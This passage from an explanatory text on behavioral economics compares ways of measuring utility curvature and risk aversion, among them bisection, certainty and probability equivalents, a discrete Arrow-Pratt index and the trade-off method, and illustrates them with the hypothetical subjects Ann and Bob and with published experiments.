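| 1 | $38.50 | $12.50 | $38.50 | $12.59 |

After three questions, neither person's steps shrink, so both seem to have concave utility. Ann's points are correct but too far apart to show where her curve steepens. After four more questions, her steps between $13.50 and $38.50 are $5, $7.50, $6.25 and $6.25. The third step is smaller than the second, which shows that her curve steepens there.

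The extra round does more harm than good for Bob. His steps become $2.79, $3.84, $3.84, $5.29, $3.84, $5.29, $5.29 and $7.29. The first three questions had suggested a concave utility curve with a clear bend. Now the fifth step is smaller than the fourth, so an experimenter who trusted expected utility would conclude that his utility is not concave, though it is a straight line. Both conclusions result from the procedure's assumption that he gives a probability of one half a weight of one half, when he gives it 0.42.

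Wakker and Deneffe mention a check that would show that Bob violates expected utility. Under expected utility, an even chance of the amounts with utilities 0.25 and 0.75 must be as good as the amount with utility 0.5. Ann meets this condition, finding an even chance of $7.25 or $26 as good as $13.50. Bob values an even chance of $7.63 or $25.91 at $15.32, less than the $16.77 that has utility 0.5 for him. Another remedy is to use a probability that people tend to weight correctly, which on average is about one third. Bob's weight for one third is 0.336, and he values a one-third chance of $38.50, with $1 otherwise, at $13.60, close to its mean of $13.50. But Wakker and Deneffe note that a particular person may still misweight a probability that people weight correctly on average.

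Bisection also builds later questions on earlier answers. If a risk-neutral person answers every question perfectly except the first, where they say $20.75 instead of $19.75, the steps come out as $9.88, $9.88, $8.88 and $8.88. A one-dollar error has turned a straight line into a curve that is not concave. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, objected to the usual methods because chaining passes on any bias and can magnify it, because the resulting utilities depend on the probability used in the questions, and because the range of amounts keeps changing. Their alternative replaces the sure amount with a second lottery. If a chance p of a large prize is as good as a larger chance q of a small one, and both pay nothing otherwise, then the small prize has p/q times the utility of the large one. This removes certainty from the questions, but the experimenter still has to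 assume that people weight outcomes by the stated probabilities.

When Wakker and Deneffe used bisection on 36 people, with hypothetical investments worth hundreds of thousands of marks or guilders, the average curve was close to concave. On a scale from 0 to 1, the steps averaged 0.22, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.30. The drop from the second to the third was not statistically significant. Eleven of the 36 answered exactly as a risk-neutral person would.

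### Certainty equivalents in thirty countries

L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) compare certainty equivalents across 30 countries in *All Over the Map*. They gave 28 lotteries to 2,939 students and paid each student for one randomly chosen decision, with stakes adjusted for purchasing power. Fourteen of the lotteries involved only gains. Seven of these paid either the equivalent of €20 or nothing, and the probability of winning ranged from 1/8 to 7/8, so any change in risk attitude from one to the next had to come from the probability.

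In every country, students became less tolerant of risk as the probability of winning rose. Students in poorer countries were more tolerant of risk on average. German, Australian and American students were among the most cautious, while those in Ethiopia, Peru, Nicaragua and Nigeria were the least cautious. Studies within countries usually find the opposite, that richer people tend to take more risk. The difference between countries does not seem to come from recruiting students, who might belong to unusually well-off families in poor countries, because a separate study found similar attitudes in a representative rural sample in Ethiopia.

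These results do not come straight from the certainty equivalents, however. L'Haridon and Vieider's main analysis is parametric. It assumes that utility for gains is a straight line, as Bob's is, and that people weight probabilities by a formula of the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. A lower α makes people less sensitive to changes in probability except near 0 and 1, and a higher β lowers every weight. Across all countries, the estimates for gains were 0.60 for α and 0.91 for β. With these estimates, a student would value a 1/8 chance of €20 at about €4.90, nearly double its mean of €2.50, and a 7/8 chance at about €15.30, below its mean of €17.50. The estimated α was below 0.9 in every country, and β was lower in poorer countries.

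L'Haridon and Vieider assumed linear utility because curvature and probability weighting are hard to tell apart when each person gives few, noisy answers. Under that assumption, the weight on x in a lottery paying x or y is (CE − y)/(x − y), where CE is the certainty equivalent. The weights therefore need no formula of their own, though utility still does. The main results do not depend on linearity. In their *Supplement to "All over the map"* (2019), they used an exponential utility function instead and found slightly concave utility for gains in nearly every country. The link with national income remained, and students in poorer countries also had less concave utility. This analysis estimates curvature but does not test for it.

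For results that don't depend on a fitted formula, we have to go back to Vieider and colleagues, who used the same experiment. They calculated the risk premium for each lottery and averaged the results. Students in every Western country were risk averse on average, except in the United Kingdom, where most of the students had parents from Pakistan or India. Students in Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Peru, among others, were significantly risk seeking. Averaged over all countries, the premium was negative at small probabilities of winning and positive at moderate and large ones. Dividing each premium by the lottery's expected value made no qualitative difference.

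Under expected utility, the negative premiums at small probabilities would rule out concave utility, but they would not by themselves rule out expected utility. When the prizes stay fixed and only the probability changes, expected utility can explain any pattern in which the certainty equivalent rises with the probability, because we can set the utility of the certainty equivalent of a p chance of the top prize equal to p. If experimenters gave Bob every probability of winning $38.50 rather than $1, they could describe all his answers with an S-shaped utility function that first steepens and then flattens. To distinguish that function from probability weighting, they would have to change the prizes as well.

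### Is certainty special?

A certainty equivalent always compares a lottery with a sure amount. If people value certainty for its own sake, beyond what any utility function allows (the certainty effect), the certainty equivalent will be too low and the risk premium will include an extra amount for certainty. Psychologists and economists have usually looked for this effect in pairs of choices like those of the money managers who preferred a sure $25,000 but switched when the sure option was removed.

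In *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) asked 800 people for the amount m that would make an r chance of m as good as an r × p chance of $30. When r is 1, m is certain, so it is an ordinary certainty equivalent. Under expected utility, r cancels out, so m should be the same for every r. The 24,000 answers covered nine values of p and 21 of r. The table below gives some of the average premiums, meaning $30 × p minus m.

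| p | Premium when r = 1 | Premium when r = 0.5 | Premium when r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$3.33 | −$3.86 | −$5.69 |
| 0.5 | $2.26 | $3.54 | $0.02 |
| 0.8 | $8.14 | $7.77 | $5.77 |

The premium did not drop as soon as r fell below 1, as it should have if certainty carried a reward of its own. Averaged over all nine values of p, it was $2.94 when m was certain and $3.23 when r was 0.95, and it fell clearly only when both chances were tiny. The sign of the premium depends mostly on p. Probability weighting with linear utility predicts otherwise, because the weights apply to the actual chances r and r × p. When Farres and colleagues fitted such a model to the nine ordinary certainty equivalents, they got the familiar curve that overweights small probabilities, but fitting the same formula to all the data gave a curve that underweights every probability. So a weighting function that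 describes ordinary certainty equivalents well may not describe choices between two risky options.

Averages can hide a minority who behave differently. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, used a different measure and concluded that expected utility works well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of people. Part of the disagreement may come from method. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues warned in the 2024 version of their paper that the paired choices used in most earlier experiments can give biased evidence. In the 2026 version, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, they mapped two classic departures from expected utility over a wide range of probabilities and found patterns that no leading alternative model explains.

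A single certainty equivalent is also noisy. When Farres and colleagues asked people the same question twice, with at least three other questions in between, the correlation between the two answers was only about 0.57. So even if someone follows expected utility, one answer slightly above a lottery's mean is weak evidence against their utility being concave.

### Probability equivalents

An experimenter can also fix the sure amount and vary the probability in the lottery until the person finds the two equally good, which gives a probability equivalent. To match a sure $19.75, Ann would need about a 64% chance of $38.50, with $1 otherwise, and Bob would need about 65%. Under expected utility, this probability is the utility of the sure amount on a scale where $1 has utility 0 and $38.50 has utility 1, so a single question gives a point on the utility curve without chaining.

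The certainty equivalence and probability equivalence methods should agree. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by using a person's answer to one question to set up the other. Bob says that an even chance of $1 or $38.50 is worth $16.77. If the experimenter later asks him what chance of getting $38.50 rather than $1 would be as good as a sure $16.77, he should say 50%. Any weighting he gives to probabilities is the same in both questions, so the test applies to expected utility and to models that transform probabilities, as long as answers contain no random error. People's answers were inconsistent in all four experiments, and the size of the inconsistency depended on their initial attitude to risk and on whether the question was about gains or losses.

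Hershey and Schoemaker showed that random error could cause bias but could not produce the pattern they observed. They favoured a change of reference point as the explanation. A person who is offered a fixed sum may think of it as already theirs, so that the lottery's low prize looks like a loss and its high prize like a gain. Since people dislike losses, they demand a higher probability than their certainty equivalent would imply. The two also tried five other explanations, including anchoring and regret, and none could produce the whole pattern alone.

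Wakker and Deneffe also found that probability equivalents made utility look more curved than certainty equivalents did, both for money and for years of life. They suggested another reason, that people pay more attention to the scale they answer on, so naming a probability makes the risk more prominent. Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, designed two experiments to isolate the reference point. People were almost risk neutral when the gamble stayed fixed and the sure amount changed, and much more risk averse when the sure amount stayed fixed and the gamble changed. This fits Hershey and Schoemaker's account, and it means that the same people could appear risk neutral or risk averse depending on which option the experimenter varies.

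A more recent objection is that some of the premium may have nothing to do with risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value riskless sums of money that were split up to look like lotteries. The right premium for such a sum is zero, yet people misvalued them in much the same way as real lotteries, and those who misvalued the riskless sums most also tended to misvalue lotteries. This does not necessarily contradict prospect theory, which describes what people do and does not require their weights to be sensible. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses a certainty equivalent to measure a preference. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways of separating mistakes from genuine tastes in risky choices, one of them much like Oprea's comparison, and found that the three methods classified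 different choices as mistakes.

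## The discrete Arrow-Pratt index

The Arrow-Pratt index measures how fast the slope of utility changes at a single amount of money. No experimenter can observe that rate of change. Baillon and L'Haridon replace the single amount with an interval, for example from $16 to $38.50. They use two of a person's indifferences to calculate a discrete index for the interval, without a formula for utility. They also give a robust version for people who, like Bob, weight probabilities.

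### Preference midpoints

The index starts from the preference midpoint, the amount whose utility lies halfway between the utilities at the two ends of the interval. To find it, the experimenter uses bets that pay one amount on heads and another on tails. Ann finds these two bets equally good:

- $16 on heads and $6 on tails
- $28.50 on heads and $1 on tails

She also finds these two equally good:

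- $28.50 on heads and $6 on tails
- $38.50 on heads and $1 on tails

In each pair, the second bet pays $5 less on tails ($1 instead of $6). For Ann, a rise from $16 to $28.50 on heads exactly makes up for that loss, and so does a rise from $28.50 to $38.50. The two rises are therefore worth the same to her, and $28.50 is her preference midpoint between $16 and $38.50. The tails payoffs are used only to compare the two rises.

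In general, write (a, b) for a bet that pays a on heads and b on tails, and ~ for "is exactly as good as". The amount m is a preference midpoint of the interval from x to y if, for some gauge amounts r₁ and r₂,

(x, r₂) ~ (m, r₁) and (m, r₂) ~ (y, r₁)

If p is the probability of heads, these indifferences mean that under expected utility

p[u(m) − u(x)] = (1 − p)[u(r₂) − u(r₁)] = p[u(y) − u(m)]

so u(m) lies halfway between u(x) and u(y). The value of p does not matter as long as it stays the same in both comparisons. The experimenter could replace the coin with an event whose probability nobody knows, such as rain tomorrow.

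The certainty equivalent of an even chance is a special case of a preference midpoint. When the coin is fair, r₁ = x and r₂ = m, the first indifference holds automatically because both gambles pay m on one side of the coin and x on the other, with the sides swapped. The second indifference is between a sure m and an even chance of x or y. Under expected utility, Ann's certainty equivalents of $13.50 and $28.50 for the two coin flips are therefore also her preference midpoints.

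### From the midpoint to the index

Baillon and L'Haridon build their index by replacing each derivative in −u″/u′ with a slope over an interval. The average slope of utility from x to y is

S = (u(y) − u(x)) / (y − x)

To see how the slope changes, they compare the average slope from m to y with the average slope from x to m. The centers of those two pieces are ½(y − x) apart, so the change in slope per dollar is

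C = (slope from m to y − slope from x to m) / (½(y − x))

Half of the total rise in utility happens on each side of m. The slope from x to m is therefore ½(u(y) − u(x))/(m − x), and the slope from m to y is ½(u(y) − u(x))/(y − m). Putting these into C gives

C = S × (1/(y − m) − 1/(m − x))

Dividing by S and changing the sign, as in the original index, leaves

A[x, y] = 1/(m − x) − 1/(y − m)

No utility terms remain in the index, so the experimenter needs only x, m and y. The index is positive when m is closer to x than to y, as happens when utility flattens. Baillon and L'Haridon multiply the index by m to get the relative index, just as the original relative index is A(x) times x.

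| Person and method | Interval | Midpoint | Index | Relative index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $1 to $38.50 | $13.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Ann | $16 to $38.50 | $28.50 | −0.02 | −0.57 |
| Bob, from certainty equivalents | $1 to $38.50 | $16.77 | 0.017 | 0.29 |
| Bob, from certainty equivalents | $16 to $38.50 | $25.46 | 0.029 | 0.74 |
| Bob, robust version | $1 to $38.50 | $19.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, robust version | $16 to $38.50 | $27.25 | 0 | 0 |

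Ann's index is positive on one interval and negative on another. Both values are correct because each describes the overall bend of her curve over its own interval. Her relative index on the wide interval is 0.54, which falls within the range of 0.37 to 0.64 obtained from the price list with prizes of $1, $16, $21 and $38.50. An experimenter who measured only that interval would make the same mistake about Ann as one who used the price list.

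Bob's index from certainty equivalents always equals about 0.65 divided by the width of the interval, so it grows without limit as the interval narrows. For a person who follows expected utility with a smooth utility curve, it would instead converge to the Arrow-Pratt index at a point.

### Uniqueness and expected utility

If a person follows expected utility, the midpoint does not depend on the gauge. With gauge amounts of $8.50 and $28.50, Ann's midpoint for the interval from $1 to $38.50 is still $13.50. Baillon and L'Haridon's first theorem applies to anyone who can rank all bets on two events consistently, prefers more money to less, and has no sudden jumps in preference. It states that such a person follows expected utility if and only if no interval has more than one discrete index.

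The proof that uniqueness implies expected utility has three main steps. If midpoints never depend on the gauge, the value of a bet is a sum of two functions, one for the amount on heads and one for the amount on tails. Midpoints also do not depend on which side of the coin the experimenter uses to measure them, so the relation between the two functions must preserve averages, which only a straight line does. The two functions are therefore multiples of one utility function, and the multipliers, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities.

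The theorem lets experimenters check expected utility. Bob's certainty equivalent puts his midpoint between $1 and $38.50 at $16.77, but other gauge amounts put it at $19.75, and both amounts cannot be halfway in utility.

Those other gauge amounts are the basis of the robust version, which covers people who follow biseparable utility. In this model, a bet that pays x₁ if one event happens and x₂ if the other does is worth

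π₁u(x₁) + (1 − π₁)u(x₂) if x₁ is the larger amount, and
(1 − π₂)u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) if x₂ is the larger amount.

Each event has a weight, π₁ or π₂, that applies when that event brings the better prize. If the two weights add up to 1, the model is expected utility. For a fair coin, both of Bob's weights are 0.42, so they add up to 0.84. Biseparable utility includes rank-dependent utility and prospect theory for gains. It also includes models for unknown probabilities, such as maxmin expected utility, in which a person has several probability estimates and values each bet by the least favorable one.

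A person who follows this model uses the same weights for as long as the same event brings the better prize. Baillon and L'Haridon therefore require both gauge amounts to be at or below x, or both to be at or above y. Ann's bets at the start of this section meet the condition because heads always paid more than tails. For the same interval, Bob finds $16 on heads and $9.17 on tails as good as $27.25 on heads and $1 on tails. He also finds $27.25 and $9.17 as good as $38.50 and $1. The weight on heads is 0.42 in all four bets and cancels out, so his midpoint is halfway in dollars and his index is zero. With a certainty equivalent, the gauge amounts are x and m. The better prize is on tails in one bet and on heads in another, so the weights do not cancel.

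Baillon and L'Haridon prove in their second theorem that, under the same background conditions, each interval has at most one robust index if and only if the person follows biseparable utility. A researcher can therefore measure curvature without knowing whether people weight probabilities or what they believe about the events. The robust index need not be unique in some models of choice under unknown probabilities, such as the smooth ambiguity model.

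The requirement on the gauge also limits which intervals an experimenter can measure. The interval from $1 to $38.50 leaves almost no room below it, so the gauge has to lie above it. If the lower gauge amount is $40, Bob's other gauge amount has to be about $65.80. If a person's utility levels off above the interval, there may be no gauge amounts large enough.

### Which properties carry over

Baillon and L'Haridon prove in their third theorem that, for smooth utility, the original Arrow-Pratt index is never negative if and only if the discrete index is never negative on any interval. Likewise, one person's Arrow-Pratt index is at least as large as another's at every amount if and only if the first person's discrete index is at least as large on every interval.

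The discrete index also shows how risk aversion changes with wealth. If adding the same sum to both ends of an interval always leaves the discrete index unchanged, always lowers it or always raises it, then the original absolute index is constant, falling or rising in wealth, respectively. For relative risk aversion, the experimenter multiplies both ends by the same number instead. Ann's index is about 0.042 on the interval from $1 to $23.50 and −0.02 on the interval $15 higher, from $16 to $38.50. Her absolute risk aversion therefore cannot be constant, and showing this doesn't require fitting CARA.

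The proof relies on a result from *Relative concave utility for risk and ambiguity* (Baillon, Driesen and Wakker, 2012) that one person's utility is more concave than another's exactly when the first person's preference midpoint is never higher than the second's on any interval. Because a lower midpoint always means a larger discrete index, the comparison between people follows. Baillon and L'Haridon get the other results by comparing a person with someone whose utility is linear, or with the same person after their wealth has changed.

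All of these results require the inequality to hold on every interval, which no experimenter can check. A single index, like a single risk premium, can therefore disprove concavity but not prove it. With the robust index, disproving concavity requires assuming only biseparable utility, not expected utility.

### How good the approximation is

Baillon and L'Haridon compared their index with the true parameter for people whose utility has a known formula. Their figures for CARA can be rescaled, because the percentage error depends only on α times the width of the interval. For a person with an α of 0.04, they imply the following:

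| Width of interval | Discrete index | Risk premium divided by half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| $50 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| $5,000 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The discrete index is more accurate on narrower intervals. On wide ones, it overstates α by up to about 44%, and the error then levels off. The last column estimates α by reversing Pratt's approximation, dividing the risk premium on an even chance by half the variance. This estimate was further from α than the discrete index at every width and every non-zero α that Baillon and L'Haridon compared.

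The risk premium on an even chance can never be more than half the gap between the prizes, while the variance grows with the square of the gap. This limits the ratio of the premium to half the variance. For a flip to win or lose $10, the ratio must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, however risk averse the person is. The discrete index avoids this limit. When m is the certainty equivalent of an even chance of x or y, the index equals the risk premium divided by ½(m − x)(y − m). For Ann's wide interval, that is $6.25 divided by 156.25, or 0.04. The product (m − x)(y − m) is the variance of a lottery over x and y whose mean is m, so it shrinks as m approaches x, and the index can take any value.

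The relative index comes even closer to the CRRA parameter ρ. On an interval from $10 to $40, it works out as follows:

| True ρ | Midpoint | Relative index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $22.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | $20.00 | 1 |
| 2 | $16.00 | 2 |
| 5 | $11.88 | 5.9 |

Baillon and L'Haridon show that the relative index is exact on every interval when ρ is 0, 1 or 2. It is also very close for values in between, at least when y is no more than four times x. We can learn little from these checks about people like Ann, whose curve bends in different directions.

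Several large surveys have used a shortcut that assumes CARA. The researcher finds the largest ω at which a person would accept an even chance of winning ω or losing half of ω. Under CARA, α is then about 0.96/ω, so a person with an α of 0.002 would accept the gamble only if ω was at most about $480. Risk-neutral and risk-seeking people would accept the gamble at any size, so they have no largest ω. Baillon and L'Haridon also calculate that a person with CRRA utility and a ρ below about 0.37 would be willing to lose more than their entire wealth, so the experimenter could not play out the gamble for real money.

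### What it takes to ask the questions

The plain index needs only one certainty equivalent for each interval, so researchers can calculate it from existing data from many experiments. The robust index needs both indifferences. To show that it can be measured, Baillon and L'Haridon adapt Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method into an algorithm for finding robust midpoints and demonstrate how to use it in an experiment.

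Baillon and L'Haridon acknowledge that two indifferences already make the questions complex, because the experimenter has to find both at once to control the interval. Suppose everyone gets $16 as the lower end and gauge amounts of $1 and $6. Ann's answers are $28.50 and then $38.50, but Bob's are $22.89 and then $29.77. To measure Bob on the same interval as Ann, the experimenter has to raise the $6 to $9.17, and can only learn that amount from Bob's own answers. Other definitions of a preference midpoint need three or four indifferences, which is why they chose this one.

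Noise is a further difficulty, because narrow intervals give a better approximation in theory but magnify small mistakes. Suppose a risk-neutral person gives a midpoint that is 50 cents too low. The index should be zero, but it comes out at 0.003 on the interval from $1 to $38.50. On an interval only $10 wide, it comes out at 0.04, as large as Ann's.

### Drawing a flexible curve

Another way to measure the Arrow-Pratt index without assuming a formula for utility is to find several points on the utility curve, draw a flexible curve through them and calculate the index from that curve. *Measuring Utility* (Schneider, Ibanez and Riener, 2022) describes a method of this kind. *Advances and Applications of Experimental Measures to Test Behavioral Saving Theories* (Schneider, 2017) uses a new method to measure the strength of risk preferences among poor households in Bogotá.

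Schneider, Ibanez and Riener take utility points from certainty equivalents of 50-50 gambles, as in bisection. They fit a penalized spline to the points, which is a smooth curve made of many short polynomial pieces, because straight lines between the points would have no curvature and the corners would have no second derivative. The fit balances closeness to the points against smoothness. They choose the weight on smoothness by leaving out two of a person's six points at a time, predicting them from the rest, and picking the weight that gives the best predictions on average over all 15 pairs. The curve must rise throughout and have utility 0 at the lowest amount and 1 at the highest.

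In their simulations, the index from the spline curve had a correlation of 0.96 with the true Arrow-Pratt index. With straight lines between the points, the correlation was only 0.37, and it fell to about zero when the answers included simulated mistakes. CRRA did as well as the spline, at 0.97, but the simulated people all had utilities that came from a formula. Schneider and Sutter's *Supplemental Appendix to Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* reports correlations above 0.99 from a later simulation, but every simulated utility curve was either concave throughout or convex throughout. Neither test shows how well the method would recover a curve like Ann's.

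Schneider and Sutter used the method with 658 children and adolescents in four German schools in 2018. Each student made 18 choices between a sure amount and an even chance of two prizes, which gave six certainty equivalents. The first lottery paid 0 or 140 taler, an experimental currency that they converted into euros according to the student's age. The software first offered a sure 70 taler, then raised or lowered the amount twice depending on the student's choices. A student who chose the lottery over 70 taler, but then chose 105 and 87.50 over the lottery, got a certainty equivalent of 78.75. The true value could lie anywhere between 70 and 87.50, so even a careful student's first certainty equivalent could be off by almost 9 taler. Later questions concentrated on the widest gaps between a student's earlier answers.

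The spline estimate of the Arrow-Pratt index was positive for 70% of the students. A simpler measure, the risk premium divided by the gap between the prizes, was positive for 62% and had a correlation of 0.87 with the spline estimate. Girls were more risk averse than boys, and students with higher scores on cognitive tests were less risk averse. Age made no difference once Schneider and Sutter controlled for cognitive ability.

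The 70% may include students whose utility was not concave, because of how Schneider and Sutter average. They calculate u″ and u′ at 1,000 evenly spaced amounts, average each, and then divide. This stops the index from depending on any one level of wealth and avoids dividing by slopes close to zero. But the average of u″ over a range is the slope at the top minus the slope at the bottom, divided by the width of the range. Since utility runs from 0 to 1, the index reduces to the slope at the bottom minus the slope at the top. Ann's index would be 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, which looks like risk aversion. The flat stretch between $16 and $21 would have no effect on it. A researcher would have to look at the whole fitted curve to find out whether her utility is concave.

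The method also assumes expected utility, so it would classify Bob as risk averse. Schneider and Sutter argue that probability weighting has little effect on average when the chances are even, and report that allowing for it barely changed their results.

Their main finding is about prudence, a positive third derivative of utility. A prudent person would rather face an extra risk when well off than when badly off. Prudence was strongly related to health-related behavior such as compulsive smartphone use, while risk aversion was not. Risk aversion was related to preventing problems, environmentally friendly behavior and a preference for competitive pay. In Bogotá, Schneider, Ibanez and Riener found that prudent people saved more when their income was risky, as theory predicts. But prudence is hard to measure reliably. When Schneider, Ibanez and Riener measured the same people twice, the two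 prudence estimates had a correlation of only 0.25, though two other methods were less reliable.

Lau and Yoo (2022), in *Structural Estimation of Higher Order Risk Attitudes*, estimated a discrete utility function without assuming a formula for it. The published version, *Structural Estimation of Higher Order Risk Preferences* (2025), reports that absolute risk aversion, prudence and temperance (a negative fourth derivative of utility) vary with income in different ways. The usual formulas hide these patterns and bias the results towards prudence and temperance when people are risk averse.

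One can also bound the index without estimating utility. *Bounding risk aversion* does this with choices from budgets, while *A Simple Approach for Measuring Higher-Order Risk Attitudes* uses choices between a sure amount and a gamble. For example, a person with CARA utility and an α of 0.04 would be indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip to win $6.26 or lose $5. Under expected utility, a person who turns it down must have an index of at least 0.04 somewhere in that range of wealth, and a person who takes it must have an index of at most 0.04 somewhere in the range. Nine such choices with different gambles put the most common index between 0.00 and 0.14. The method assumes no formula for utility, but the power-expo function that Holt and Laury had used described most people's choices reasonably well.

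## The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method finds a series of amounts that are equally spaced in utility, which economists call a standard sequence. Bisection also does this, but only if people follow expected utility. The trade-off method still works when people weight probabilities, because its calculations don't use the probabilities. The robust midpoint from the previous section is the middle amount of a standard sequence with two steps.

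### From one answer to the next question

The experimenter chooses an event, such as a coin landing heads, a starting amount x₀ and two gauge amounts, r₁ and a larger r₂, which stay the same throughout. As before, (a, b) is a bet that pays a on heads and b on tails. The first question asks for the amount x₁ that makes these two bets equally good:

(x₁, r₁) ~ (x₀, r₂)

The person loses r₂ − r₁ on tails by taking the left-hand bet, and says how much more they would need on heads to make up for it. The second question puts x₁ where x₀ was and asks for x₂:

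(x₂, r₁) ~ (x₁, r₂)

The third question starts from x₂, and so on until the sequence covers the range of money that interests the experimenter.

Let p be the probability of heads. Under expected utility, the first answer means that

pu(x₁) + (1 − p)u(r₁) = pu(x₀) + (1 − p)u(r₂)

Moving the heads terms to one side and the tails terms to the other gives

p[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p)[u(r₂) − u(r₁)]

The same rearrangement of the second answer gives

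p[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p)[u(r₂) − u(r₁)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing by p, which only has to be greater than zero, leaves

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

Each later question adds another step of the same size in utility. If the sequence has n steps and we set the utility of x₀ to 0 and of xₙ to 1, the utility of xⱼ is j/n.

As with preference midpoints, the experimenter doesn't need to know p. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the event could be the success of an operation, or the experimenter could say that one outcome will "probably" happen. People may disagree about how likely that is, as long as each person's judgment stays the same across questions.

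### Which amount has to be larger

If a person weights probabilities, the weights cancel just as p did, as long as the same side of the coin brings the better prize in every bet, as with the robust midpoint. To ensure this, the experimenter keeps both gauge amounts at or below x₀, or both at or above the last amount in the sequence.

Bob's answers show how the starting amount can distort the result. With a coin, gauge amounts of $1 and $6, and a start at $6, he answers $12.89, $19.77, $26.66 and $33.55. The steps are all $6.89, as they should be for someone with linear utility. If the experimenter starts at $1 instead, the first question compares $1 on heads and $6 on tails with an unknown amount on heads and $1 on tails. Bob answers $6, because that gives him the same gamble with the sides of the coin swapped. His first step is therefore $5, while the later ones are still $6.89. The shorter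 first step makes his utility seem steeper at the bottom than further up, although it is a straight line.

### Testing for concavity

As with bisection, concave utility requires that the steps in money never shrink as the amounts rise. The table shows Ann's and Bob's results with a fair coin.

| Person | Gauge amounts | Sequence | Steps in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $1 and $7.25 | $1, $7.25, $13.50, $26, $38.50 | $6.25, $6.25, $12.50, $12.50 |
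| Ann | $1 and $6 | $1, $6, $11, $16, $28.50, $38.50 | $5, $5, $5, $12.50, $10 |
| Bob | $1 and $6 | $6, $12.89, $19.77, $26.66, $33.55 | $6.89 four times |

Ann follows expected utility, so it doesn't matter that her sequences start below the larger gauge amount. Each step in her first sequence raises her utility by 0.25, and she passes the test. She fails on the second sequence, where each step raises her utility by 0.2, because the last step is smaller in money than the one before it.

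Ann's utility is flattest between $16 and $21. In the first sequence, one step runs from $13.50 to $26, so it combines the flat stretch with a steeper stretch on each side, and its average slope happens to equal that of the final step. In the second sequence, a step begins where the flat stretch begins, so the change in slope shows. Any sequence with utility steps smaller than 0.15 would reveal this change wherever it started, because at least one of its amounts must lie between $13.50 and $21.

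Moving the gauge amounts closer together makes the steps smaller, but the experimenter learns their size only after the person has answered, and a small mistake is more likely to hide the pattern when the steps are small. Like a single risk premium, one sequence can disprove concavity but not prove it.

Standard sequences can also test the usual formulas without fitting them. Wakker and Deneffe note that utility is linear or exponential exactly when adding the same sum to every amount in a standard sequence always produces another standard sequence. Utility is power or logarithmic exactly when multiplying every amount by the same number always does so. The first test shows that Ann's utility is not CARA, as the discrete index did, because $1, $6 and $11 are equally spaced in utility for her, but adding $15 to each gives $16, $21 and $26, which are not.

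### Money and years of life

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on two groups of people who had all learned about probabilities and expected values. None of the choices were for real money, and the questions about utility for years of life could not have had real consequences.

In the life experiment, 54 students and medical residents in Copenhagen and Leiden imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before anyone could tell which. With one disease, they would live for five years after the common operation or two years after the new one. With the other, they would live for six years after the common operation, and they wrote down how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to seem equally good. Their answer replaced the six years in the next question, and so on for four questions. Most of them asked how likely each disease was, but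 the experimenters gave only a vague indication because they wanted to try the method in difficult conditions and expected that stating the probabilities would produce better results.

The analysis covers 41 of the 54 people. Nine had given incomplete answers, could not answer or had preferred fewer years to more, and for four others no lifespan was long enough to answer the last question. Average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, so the average step grew from 5.3 years to 8.4. The last step was longer than the third for 20 people and shorter for two. The evidence that steps grew was weaker for the earlier steps. The second step was longer than the first for 17 people and shorter for nine, and the third was longer than the second for 18 and shorter for ten. Nine people gave four equal steps.

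In the money experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students chose between two investments in a foreign country. If one candidate won the election there, the common investment would return 80,000 marks or guilders and the new one 10,000. If the other candidate won, the common investment would return 100,000 in the first question. For the 36 people in the analysis, the steps averaged 0.24, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.27 of the range that each person's answers covered, which suggests only slightly concave utility. Seven people had linear utility. A drawback of the method is that the experimenter fixes only one end of the sequence, so different people are tested over different ranges. The students' last answers, for example, averaged about 1.13 million and the researchers' about 0.71 million.

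### Three methods, the same people

Everyone then answered certainty-equivalent questions by bisection, over the range of their own standard sequence. The next table gives the average share of that range at which utility reached a quarter, a half and three quarters of its total rise. Linear utility would give 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Lower numbers mean more concave utility.

| Method | Years of life | Money |
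|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | 0.23, 0.46, 0.70 | 0.24, 0.48, 0.73 |
| Certainty equivalents | 0.18, 0.39, 0.63 | 0.22, 0.46, 0.70 |

If people followed expected utility, the two rows would agree. For years of life, utility was significantly more concave when measured with certainty equivalents than with the trade-off method. Nineteen people gave certainty equivalents below their trade-off answers at all three points, and six gave certainty equivalents above them at all three. The differences for money were in the same direction but not statistically significant, with ten people below at all three points and nine above.

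Twenty people in the life experiment and 35 in the money experiment also gave probability equivalents for the three middle amounts of their sequence. Under expected utility, these should have been 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. They averaged 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88 for years of life and 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79 for money. An analyst who relied on these answers would have concluded that utility for years of life was extremely concave.

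The trade-off method gave similar curves for life and money, whereas the other two methods suggested much more risk aversion for life. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that people were more cautious about years of life than about money because they departed further from expected utility, not because their utility was more concave. Bob's certainty equivalents and trade-offs differ in the same way.

The order of the questions weakens this conclusion a little. The trade-off questions always came first because the experimenters needed the answers to construct the other questions. Practice or fatigue may therefore account for part of the difference. The trade-off questions also gave no probabilities, while the certainty-equivalent questions gave even chances.

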